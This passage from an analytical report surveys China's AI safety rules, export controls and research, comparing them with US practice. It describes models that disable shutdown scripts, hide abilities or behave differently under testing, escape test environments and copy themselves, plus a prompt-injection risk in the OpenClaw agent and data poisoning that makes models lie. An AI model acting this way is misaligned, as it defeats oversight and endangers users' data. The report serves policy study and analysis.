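None of the five groups is about weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. A question about bombs could come up under terrorism, which belongs to the "socialist values" group, but a company could pass without anyone asking whether its model can help design a pathogen. The 2024 standard told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this.

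| Danger | Specific test in the CAC's review | Mentioned in official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Yes, with a pass mark | Yes |
| Discrimination, privacy violations, unreliable answers | Yes, with a pass mark | Yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes |

After the launch, the company must label what the model generates, protect users' data and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, visited Chinese technology companies in the summer of 2026. Sacks says in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China") that the main purpose of the government's review is to check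 that models follow the censorship rules.

The review may still be useful for safety. Singer and Sheehan note that CAC staff learned from the earlier rules on algorithms what information to ask companies for and which interventions were technically feasible. If the Chinese government decided to test whether every chatbot would help users with pathogens, it could add a sixth group of risks to the standard and have provincial offices applying it fairly soon. To do the same, the US government would first have to create the power to block a model's release.

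But the review mostly misses two of the routes to catastrophe. A model could escape during testing, before the developer has a public service to register, and a developer that uploads weights for foreigners to download is not offering a service in mainland China. Poe Zhao also points out that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such evaluators for American laboratories, but American regulation doesn't require them either.

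California goes further than Washington in regulating catastrophic AI risks. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish how they assess these risks and to report serious safety incidents. Unlike the CAC, California cannot keep a model off the market, but the CAC mostly checks for other dangers.

### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260 deals with severe risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first two versions and calls version 1.0 a "declaration". In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could give malicious people access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that in an extreme case AI might become self-aware and escape human control,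 but its countermeasures were general.

Version 2.0 was more practical. It contained more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, including ways to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. It also set out a scheme for grading risks, which each industry's regulators were supposed to adapt. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories.

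The framework added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. It was weaker on open weights, warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" but calling only for a more thorough assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. The Carnegie Endowment article reasonably calls this unsatisfying.

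TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is far more specific about loss of control. It describes models that disable the scripts meant to shut them down, hide their abilities when they detect a test, and break out of a test environment into real computer systems to get a better score. It says an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a network, possibly causing a large incident without warning. The preface says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and raises the possibility that the pace and direction could exceed human control. The framework also calls for research into shared rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks".

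Most of that reads like the work of an American safety researcher, but other passages clearly reflect the Chinese government's priorities. The framework lists promoting AI innovation as its first priority, and its safety risks include foreign export controls that could cut off the supply of chips. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules.

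No version of the framework is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. That could still matter in practice, because the chatbot standard is also advisory and companies have to satisfy it. But the chatbot standard has pass marks and the framework does not, so a reviewer who wanted to reject a model for deceiving its testers would have no threshold for how much deception is too much.

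TC260 may now be working on severe risks. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks Chinese safety work. At the group's first meeting, the chair called for anticipating frontier risks. But TC260's six priorities for the year, which include agent safety, guardrails and human-like chatbots, do not mention weapons, and only the work on agents and guardrails comes close to addressing loss of control. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as dealing mostly with more immediate problems, such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use, though it does suggest limits on how far an agent may act alone.

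### What China's leaders have said

The State Council revised its national emergency plan in early 2025 and named AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. That April, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Officials and scholars have since discussed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

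The first detailed attempt at such a system was a modest set of guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025 on how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guidelines mainly as a tool of content control, although they also cover cyberattacks. Since November 2025 companies that run networks in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the CAC, in most cases within four hours. This rule would presumably cover a program that escaped and damaged other computers, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything, which is the kind of early warning other developers would most want to hear about.

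AI legislation has moved slowly. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China considers it a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. The national legislature listed an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Two groups of legal scholars have written their own proposals, which the legislature is free to ignore. In early 2026, both called for rules on extreme risks, including loss of control. The proposal from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess the risk of a catastrophe and take technical measures to prevent one.

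In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also warned about how AI is advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). An official could cite the speech to justify either publishing a powerful model or withholding it.

By September the warnings were more specific. The CAC warned of loss of control and of the dangers of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI. Sacks describes a CAC-linked report on frontier AI, published that month, that covers attacks on power, transport and health systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. The report recommends evaluating systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. The Foreign Ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", in a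 statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Beijing has clearly noticed severe AI risks by now, but it is less clear whether this has changed what developers must do. China doesn't yet have safety rules for these risks, and in the early 2000s safety rules alone did little for its coal miners. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, sees "some, limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, while its regulations still generally target political and social problems.

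### Looser when behind, tighter when strong

Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind, because they want technology to produce growth, and reassert it when they feel strong. A booming economy also makes tighter rules more likely, they think, because the government can then accept harming a few companies.

| Period | How China rated its own AI | Economy | Rules |
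|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growing about 6.5% a year | Few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level, or ahead in some fields | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Softened |
| Since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Uncertain |

The best evidence for the theory is the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023. The CAC's April draft required companies to guarantee that their training data and everything their models produced were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could do. ChatGPT had just shown how far behind China was, and more than a fifth of young people in Chinese cities were out of work. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, and Baidu quietly lobbied for changes. The final version in July was much softer, and the state planning agency, whose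 job is growth, signed it second, after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

Four periods are not many, though, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries between them knowing how the story went. They say technological confidence and the economy moved together until 2025. But in the first period growth was healthy and there were hardly any rules, which fits the half of the theory about confidence better than the half about growth. (There was also less to regulate in 2017.)

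Beijing's actions since they wrote in July 2025 also fit the first half. The economy did not boom, but Chinese models kept improving and regulation increased. In July 2026 alone, China introduced rules or guidance on AI ethics, agents and chatbots that imitate people, according to *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026).

If the theory is right, it is mildly reassuring about catastrophic risk, because rules would be loosest while Chinese models are least capable and would tighten as the models caught up. It also limits the argument that a country takes more risk when it is slightly behind, since that recklessness would fade as the gap closed. However, the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 was about monopolies, data and online content. Another tightening could restrict what chatbots say without reducing the risk that AI helps someone create a dangerous pathogen.

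### OpenClaw

In early 2026 many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent first written by an Austrian programmer. OpenClaw can read a user's files and messages and run programs on their computer, while a chatbot only answers questions. Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters", after its lobster mascot.

On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of the software carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies, explained the dangers in more detail. One was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, for instance by sending out the user's private data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Posts about the manual drew more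 than a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely.

Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi reportedly encouraged the boom at the same time, proposing subsidies in March for businesses that built on OpenClaw. If so, central agencies were worrying about accidents while local officials pursued growth, much as in the coal mines. The subsidies cannot have started the boom, because the software had already spread widely. They were probably a minor factor, and the newsletter's detailed account of the warnings doesn't mention them.

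Beijing handled this fairly well. The agencies warned the public in language people wanted to share, then advised companies and cloud providers. They took about six weeks to move from a notice for specialists to a national campaign. That was fast enough for leaked data but would have been too slow for a program that spreads by itself.

The OpenClaw episode is a poor test of whether officials would hide an AI accident. OpenClaw was foreign, anyone could inspect its code, and experts abroad were already discussing its flaws, so no Chinese official risked losing their job over it. A failure at a developer that a province had invested in would be a harder test.

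### Who may have the weights

Any control on open weights has to come before publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing interest among Chinese scholars in treating models differently according to how powerful they are. At a court-convened roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the government. Frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish anything that bears on national security.

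Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Two legal scholars at Tongji University don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they think this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They want a permanent centre to assess the risks and track where models spread.

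A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing models makes little difference. He argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country with enough already has better models. This argument is weak as a general defence of publication because criminals can rent processors, a single running copy may be enough for some kinds of harm, and the engineer considered only threats to China.

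The government's own discussions began with a different worry, which was protecting Chinese AI technology as a trade secret. From June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to their best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). Officials raised the idea of making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence, according to a Reuters report summarised in RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). During the talks, Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable models China had produced, without being stopped.

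On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or ranked in the world's top ten.

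The thresholds measure size and prestige better than danger. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four had passed the threshold of two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, while DeepSeek's and Zhipu's were all smaller. A developer could deliberately build a smaller model to stay under that limit. The top-ten condition can refer to any of several rankings, including one for safety, so in theory a model could need a licence because it ranked highly for safety.

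Another part of the draft directly targets dangerous technologies. It would ban all exports of AI with strong cyberattack abilities, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The criteria include success at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments and self-replicating. The draft would also ban exports of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said the AI controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the full list also covers solar panels and systems for detecting deepfakes, so safety cannot be the only motive.

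The rules' effect will depend on the exemptions. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The government has promised "automatic" licences for open-source exports after that, and Colville asks whether these will be more than extra paperwork. The published thresholds don't require officials to check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. If officials used the licences to do so, China would have its first binding test for the worst dangers of open weights.

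The public could comment on the catalogue until 15 November. It was still a draft two days later, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N). However, one part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including the licensing of a model's weights to users abroad. The commerce ministry should therefore at least learn what is leaving the country.

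### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of diplomats with other priorities. The talks stalled, then restarted around Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. That September, shortly before Xi Jinping went to Washington, negotiators agreed to start a new dialogue, and the United States proposed that each country notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security.

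Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* said the first session was due in November. Sacks wrote that month that leaders from both capitals were about to meet in Shenzhen. The newsletter Sinocism argued in *Xi's India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI* that both governments see themselves as struggling for their own countries more than for humanity, and doubted that they could bridge the gap even if they wanted to.

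Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down AI development. When Amodei called on developers to pace their work that September, the Trump administration rejected the idea and the state-run newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Chan attributes China's reluctance to its companies' slower progress and smaller supply of computing power, which lead them to believe that AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. On that view, a slowdown would take away their chance to catch up in order to protect them from something they don't expect soon.

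An arrangement for reporting incidents would require much less, and it would address the best-supported part of Drexel and Kelley's argument, that China hides accidents. But it would depend on China disclosing them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's policy on open weights. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects that it would not share what had happened. American companies and officials might also be slow to report an embarrassing incident to Beijing.

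### How much the rules are worth

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI rules look strict but regulators enforce them leniently. The government wants the industry to grow, and it also invests in AI companies and buys from them. She warns that regulators may therefore act too late to prevent accidents, or even disasters.

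Enforcement now looks more uneven than lenient. The CAC has renewed a campaign against what it calls "chaos" in AI applications, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*. Sacks heard when she visited that several companies had removed their companion chatbots from app stores because they were so worried about the new rules on them. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made clear that companies that produce or sell AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage property. Regulators seem strict about harms that anger the public or embarrass the party. But no rule requires a test for risks from pathogens or loss of control, so the CAC has no such test to enforce.

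Remler's view of the rules as an instrument of political control is largely right about the binding ones, as the list of 31 risks shows. A September 2026 article by China's minister of state security also supports his view, describing AI as a weapon of "cognitive warfare" and a direct threat to the country's political security. But a wish to censor doesn't explain why TC260 worries about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. A party that wants to control everything also has a selfish reason to fear AI it can't control. The two aims mainly compete for attention, since CAC officials who are testing chatbots on Tiananmen have less time to test them on smallpox.

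CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry that also tests AI models, published a broad report on AI safety in late 2025. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT accepted that highly capable AI might escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

That approach is reasonable for ordinary risks but ranks catastrophic ones badly. Few governments would give medium-to-low priority to a problem that kills a thousand people every year, yet a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills a million has the same expected death toll. Waiting until the danger looks near also leaves little time to develop tests. In CAICT's defence, many Western experts also think loss of control is unlikely soon, and officials might not have read the rest if the think tank had put that risk first.

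CAICT may already be changing its position. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark it uses to test models, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

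## Safety research in China

Chinese regulators have not set a passing score for tests of whether a model deceives its testers or helps someone make a pathogen. To set one, they would need people who can measure these behaviors, and China has far more of them than it did in 2023. But safety research makes a catastrophe less likely only if it changes the safeguards on the models that companies release.

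### Counting the papers

Most of what foreigners know about the size of the field comes from Concordia AI. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gives an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Concordia published a new edition in July 2026, with a website for exploring its database of papers. For The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz looked through the database and found a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026.

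Labenz calls this a more than tenfold rise, but the multiple is large mainly because the count starts near zero. From Concordia's 2024 average, output rose three- to fourfold in two years.

The number of Chinese AI safety papers depends on what "safety" means. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for forbidden political content as well as for dangerous malfunctions. Concordia counts only work relevant to frontier models, including tests of whether a model seeks power or could help with biological weapons, and research on "unlearning", which makes a model forget something it has learned. But a method that makes a model forget how to grow a virus can also make it forget the Tiananmen protests. The number of papers is therefore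 a better measure of Chinese technical skill than of Chinese concern about catastrophe.

Safety is a very small part of Chinese AI research. Stanford's AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023 and attributed about 23 percent of them to China, or more than 4,600 a month. Sixty safety papers a month would be a little over 1 percent of that, though the two counts cover different years and use different definitions.

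The share is also small elsewhere. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, using a much broader definition of safety, estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022. Roughly 40 percent of those safety papers had American authors and 12 percent had Chinese ones. For 2026, Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. At the low end of that range, China has already caught up, and at the high end, it produces perhaps a fifth as many. Neither count includes unpublished company research, which would probably add more to the American total.

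Chinese researchers are strongest in testing models for dangerous behaviour. By spring 2026 many of them were working on agents, and AI Safety in China describes a wave of papers in which agents put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised what they were doing as legitimate. Others work on the safety of robots and of models that design proteins. Little research was done in 2024 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the field has grown since. Labenz found hardly any interest in giving a model good character, as opposed to making it follow clear rules. He repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to build an AI on Confucian ethics, and one professor answered that his generation were all engineers who had never studied philosophy.

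### Who does the research

In the United States, much safety research began at small nonprofits funded by one or two wealthy donors, and much of it now happens inside companies. China has no comparable nonprofits, according to Labenz, so most of the work takes place in universities and state-backed institutes. Researchers there have academic careers to consider, which may make it harder to spend ten years on an unpopular idea.

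Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most systematic testing for severe risks. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it has a stake in the results.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, produces tests and policy reports. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for frontier risks that the institute published in February 2026. Twenty of the paper's 21 authors list the institute as an affiliation, and most also list Zeng's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Counting institutes may therefore overstate the size of the field.

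Tsinghua University in Beijing has both technical and policy researchers. In July 2026 its College of AI opened an AI safety hub, and Labenz attended the launch. Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where independent safety researchers share offices. Their slides credited earlier work by American and British groups, including UK AISI. Labenz could find no coverage of the event in English, which suggests that the hub was not mainly meant to impress foreigners, although Tsinghua does hope to bring in researchers from abroad.

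The China AI Safety and Development Association focuses much more on foreigners. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other countries followed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the American think tank IAPS, found no single Chinese equivalent but several government-linked bodies doing similar work. The international network of institutes left China out at first, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China announced the association just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and launched it on the summit's sidelines.

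*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of scientists who began worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their concerns gained standing in China after Chinese experts took part in the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The most surprising member is a centre under the industry ministry that specialises in promoting industrial development. Tsinghua seems to have the central role, since the association uses the university's address and telephone number.

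The association's authority is uncertain. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

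### What the scientists say

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua's College of AI, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is an important adviser to the State Council. In 2024 they co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned of large-scale loss of life and an irreversible loss of human control, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

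In 2023 Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the United Nations Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Xue and Zeng signed a list of "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

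Zeng's collaborations with industry are more cautious. He co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says catastrophic and existential risks need "forward-looking assessment" because too little is known about what could trigger them. But where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance, which is stricter than anything Chinese regulators require.

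Zhou Bowen is best known for the "45-degree law", which he presented in 2024. It holds that if capability and safety are plotted on a graph, a model's progress should follow the diagonal, with neither getting ahead of the other. Labenz reports that few people in the Chinese field dispute that China is below the line today, with safety lagging capability. The law is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit. It also allows a developer to move as fast as it likes, provided that safety keeps up.

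These scientists are prominent but may not be typical. One Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that his colleagues didn't share estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, and asked, "Do Americans do that?" He also said that people had not read *AI 2027*, a much-discussed American scenario about superintelligence, because it was "too political".

Several Americans went to China in 2026 to hear such views in person, though visitors who ask about safety tend to meet people who care about it. Kelly and colleagues went in the spring, made what they called the American case on loss of control, and listened to the Chinese response. WIRED's Will Knight went in the summer to find out whether the two countries could benefit from working together on AI safety. Labenz came away thinking that Chinese safety researchers are "just like us". He learned that one large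 Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day, and he doubts that many American companies do the same. Labenz paid for his own trip, but Anthropic sponsors his podcast. He promised not to name the people he met, so nobody else can check what they told him.

### Lines and zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It is the most developed Chinese scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and risks to society as a whole. Its six stages range from identifying a risk to assigning responsibility for managing it.

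In the framework, a "red line" is an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. To draw the lines, evaluators consider what a model can do, who might misuse it, and the setting in which people use it. For instance, a model that can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure is more dangerous if anonymous users can download it than if one hospital runs it under supervision.

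A model that crosses no line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone it must stop development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers tested 18 models, eight of them Chinese and nine American.

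| Risk area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

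No model crossed a red line. But 13 of the 18, including all eight Chinese ones, had published weights, so their developers could no longer impose the access controls that the yellow zone requires.

The biological result is the most worrying because the researchers could not reach a conclusion without more detailed study of how an attacker might use a model. A new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese and none from DeepSeek. It updates the results for the first five areas in the table but not for biology and chemistry.

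In November 2026 Concordia and Zhipu, now called Z.AI, published a companion to the framework's second version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capability should trigger concern sooner in an open model, because the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data. Three Zhipu employees contributed to the document, a rare case of a leading Chinese developer helping to write guidance that could restrict its own releases.

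The companion keeps the original framework's red lines, including the one on loss of control, but leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open weights make worse. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases this risk, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is a weak reason to leave it out, because waiting for good evidence could mean waiting for an accident, and a developer can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not on someone else's.

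### Copying, cheating and contamination

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI had already crossed one of the red lines from the 2024 Beijing meeting. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, published that December, Xudong Pan and colleagues connected two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let them run commands on a computer, then told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. In a larger study in 2025, the Fudan team found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

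Yet a few months later Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model past any red line, and most in the green zone for self-replication. The two teams define a red line differently. The Fudan team gave each system access to its own weights on a machine with little to stop it, and counted a successful copy as crossing the line. Shanghai AI Laboratory defines a red line as an outcome that threatens the public, which would require a system to spread to other people's computers and keep running there. Fudan's result is good evidence that copying is technically easy for a model with access to its own weights, but much weaker evidence that any model could escape from a guarded data centre.

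The same Fudan group found that safety tests may make models look safer than they are. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025), Yihe Fan and colleagues gave models standard safety tests and had another AI system read their written reasoning for signs that they knew they were being tested. In the first version of the paper, reasoning models recognised a test 16 percent more often than other models. Giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety score by 19 percent. The word "faking" suggests an intention that the experiment couldn't show, since a model might have learned to be more careful with questions that look like exam questions. Either way, the score would mislead a regulator about how safely the model behaves in ordinary use.

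To study how easily a model picks up dishonesty, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models on data containing a small share of bad examples, then checked whether the models lied about unrelated subjects. They did when bad examples made up 1 to 5 percent of the data, or 100 to 500 out of 10,000 training examples. A company that adapts an open model using material from the internet could easily include that many bad examples without noticing.

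The same researchers let agents build up memories and write their own tools. Some agents learned unsafe shortcuts this way, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that talked to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. In hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium problems quickly but failed at those that required long planning. That result covers models available by the end of January 2026 and probably does not hold for the stronger ones released since.

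This work is comparable to what American and British groups publish, and the Shanghai researchers tested both American and Chinese models. It is further evidence against Drexel and Kelley's premise that few people in China worry about AI accidents.

### Whether anyone acts on it

There seems to be no publicly known case of a Chinese company delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because researchers had found something dangerous. Such a case would be the clearest proof that safety research influences developers. The closest example is Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, but nothing public shows that outside research prompted it. Another good sign would be a developer letting an institute test a model before release and publishing the results. UK AISI already tests some American models before release.

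Some of the effort serves diplomacy. Singer and colleagues say the association's main function is to represent China abroad, and they think the government backs it mostly to gain a part in global discussions. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest add that the association faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence. When the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

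Most academics, in China as in America, write papers because their careers depend on it, which explains 50 or 60 technical papers a month better than diplomacy does. A paper written to win a promotion can still contain a useful test, but its author has little reason to spend another year persuading a company to adopt the test.

Labenz suggests that companies also ignore such work because both they and officials regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and MiniMax and other Chinese developers joined the pledge later. Labenz reported in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese signatories had not published theirs. If he is right about the reason, researchers would do better to persuade regulators than developers.

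Chinese safety researchers have made some progress in getting officials' attention. Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, spoke about loss of control at the association's session of the World AI Conference that July. A year later, Xi Jinping told the same conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster. Cynics take "control" to mean the party's control over society, a reading Labenz considers incomplete but not wrong. TC260's latest framework warns of models that hide their abilities during tests, a danger similar to the one the Fudan team had studied the year before. The timing is consistent with officials listening to Chinese researchers, but officials could have read the same warnings in American papers.

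Zhou's place on TC260 is the most promising way to turn research into rules. AI Safety in China reports that his vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute, among others, and that at the group's first meeting he proposed that countries recognise one another's test results. If TC260 turned his laboratory's yellow lines into tests with pass marks, companies would probably have to take them as seriously as the chatbot standard.

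Research institutes in China don't decide which models are released. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for either model evaluation or release decisions. The American researchers best placed to stop a dangerous release work for the developers and can examine a model during training, though their employers can overrule them. A professor at Fudan usually doesn't see a model until its public release, and by then others may have downloaded it.

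## Safeguards and incidents at Chinese and American developers

Developers themselves decide how long to test a model, what protections to build and whether to publish the weights. If a catastrophe is more likely to start in China, these decisions should differ between Chinese and American developers. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades five American companies, three Chinese ones and the French developer Mistral.

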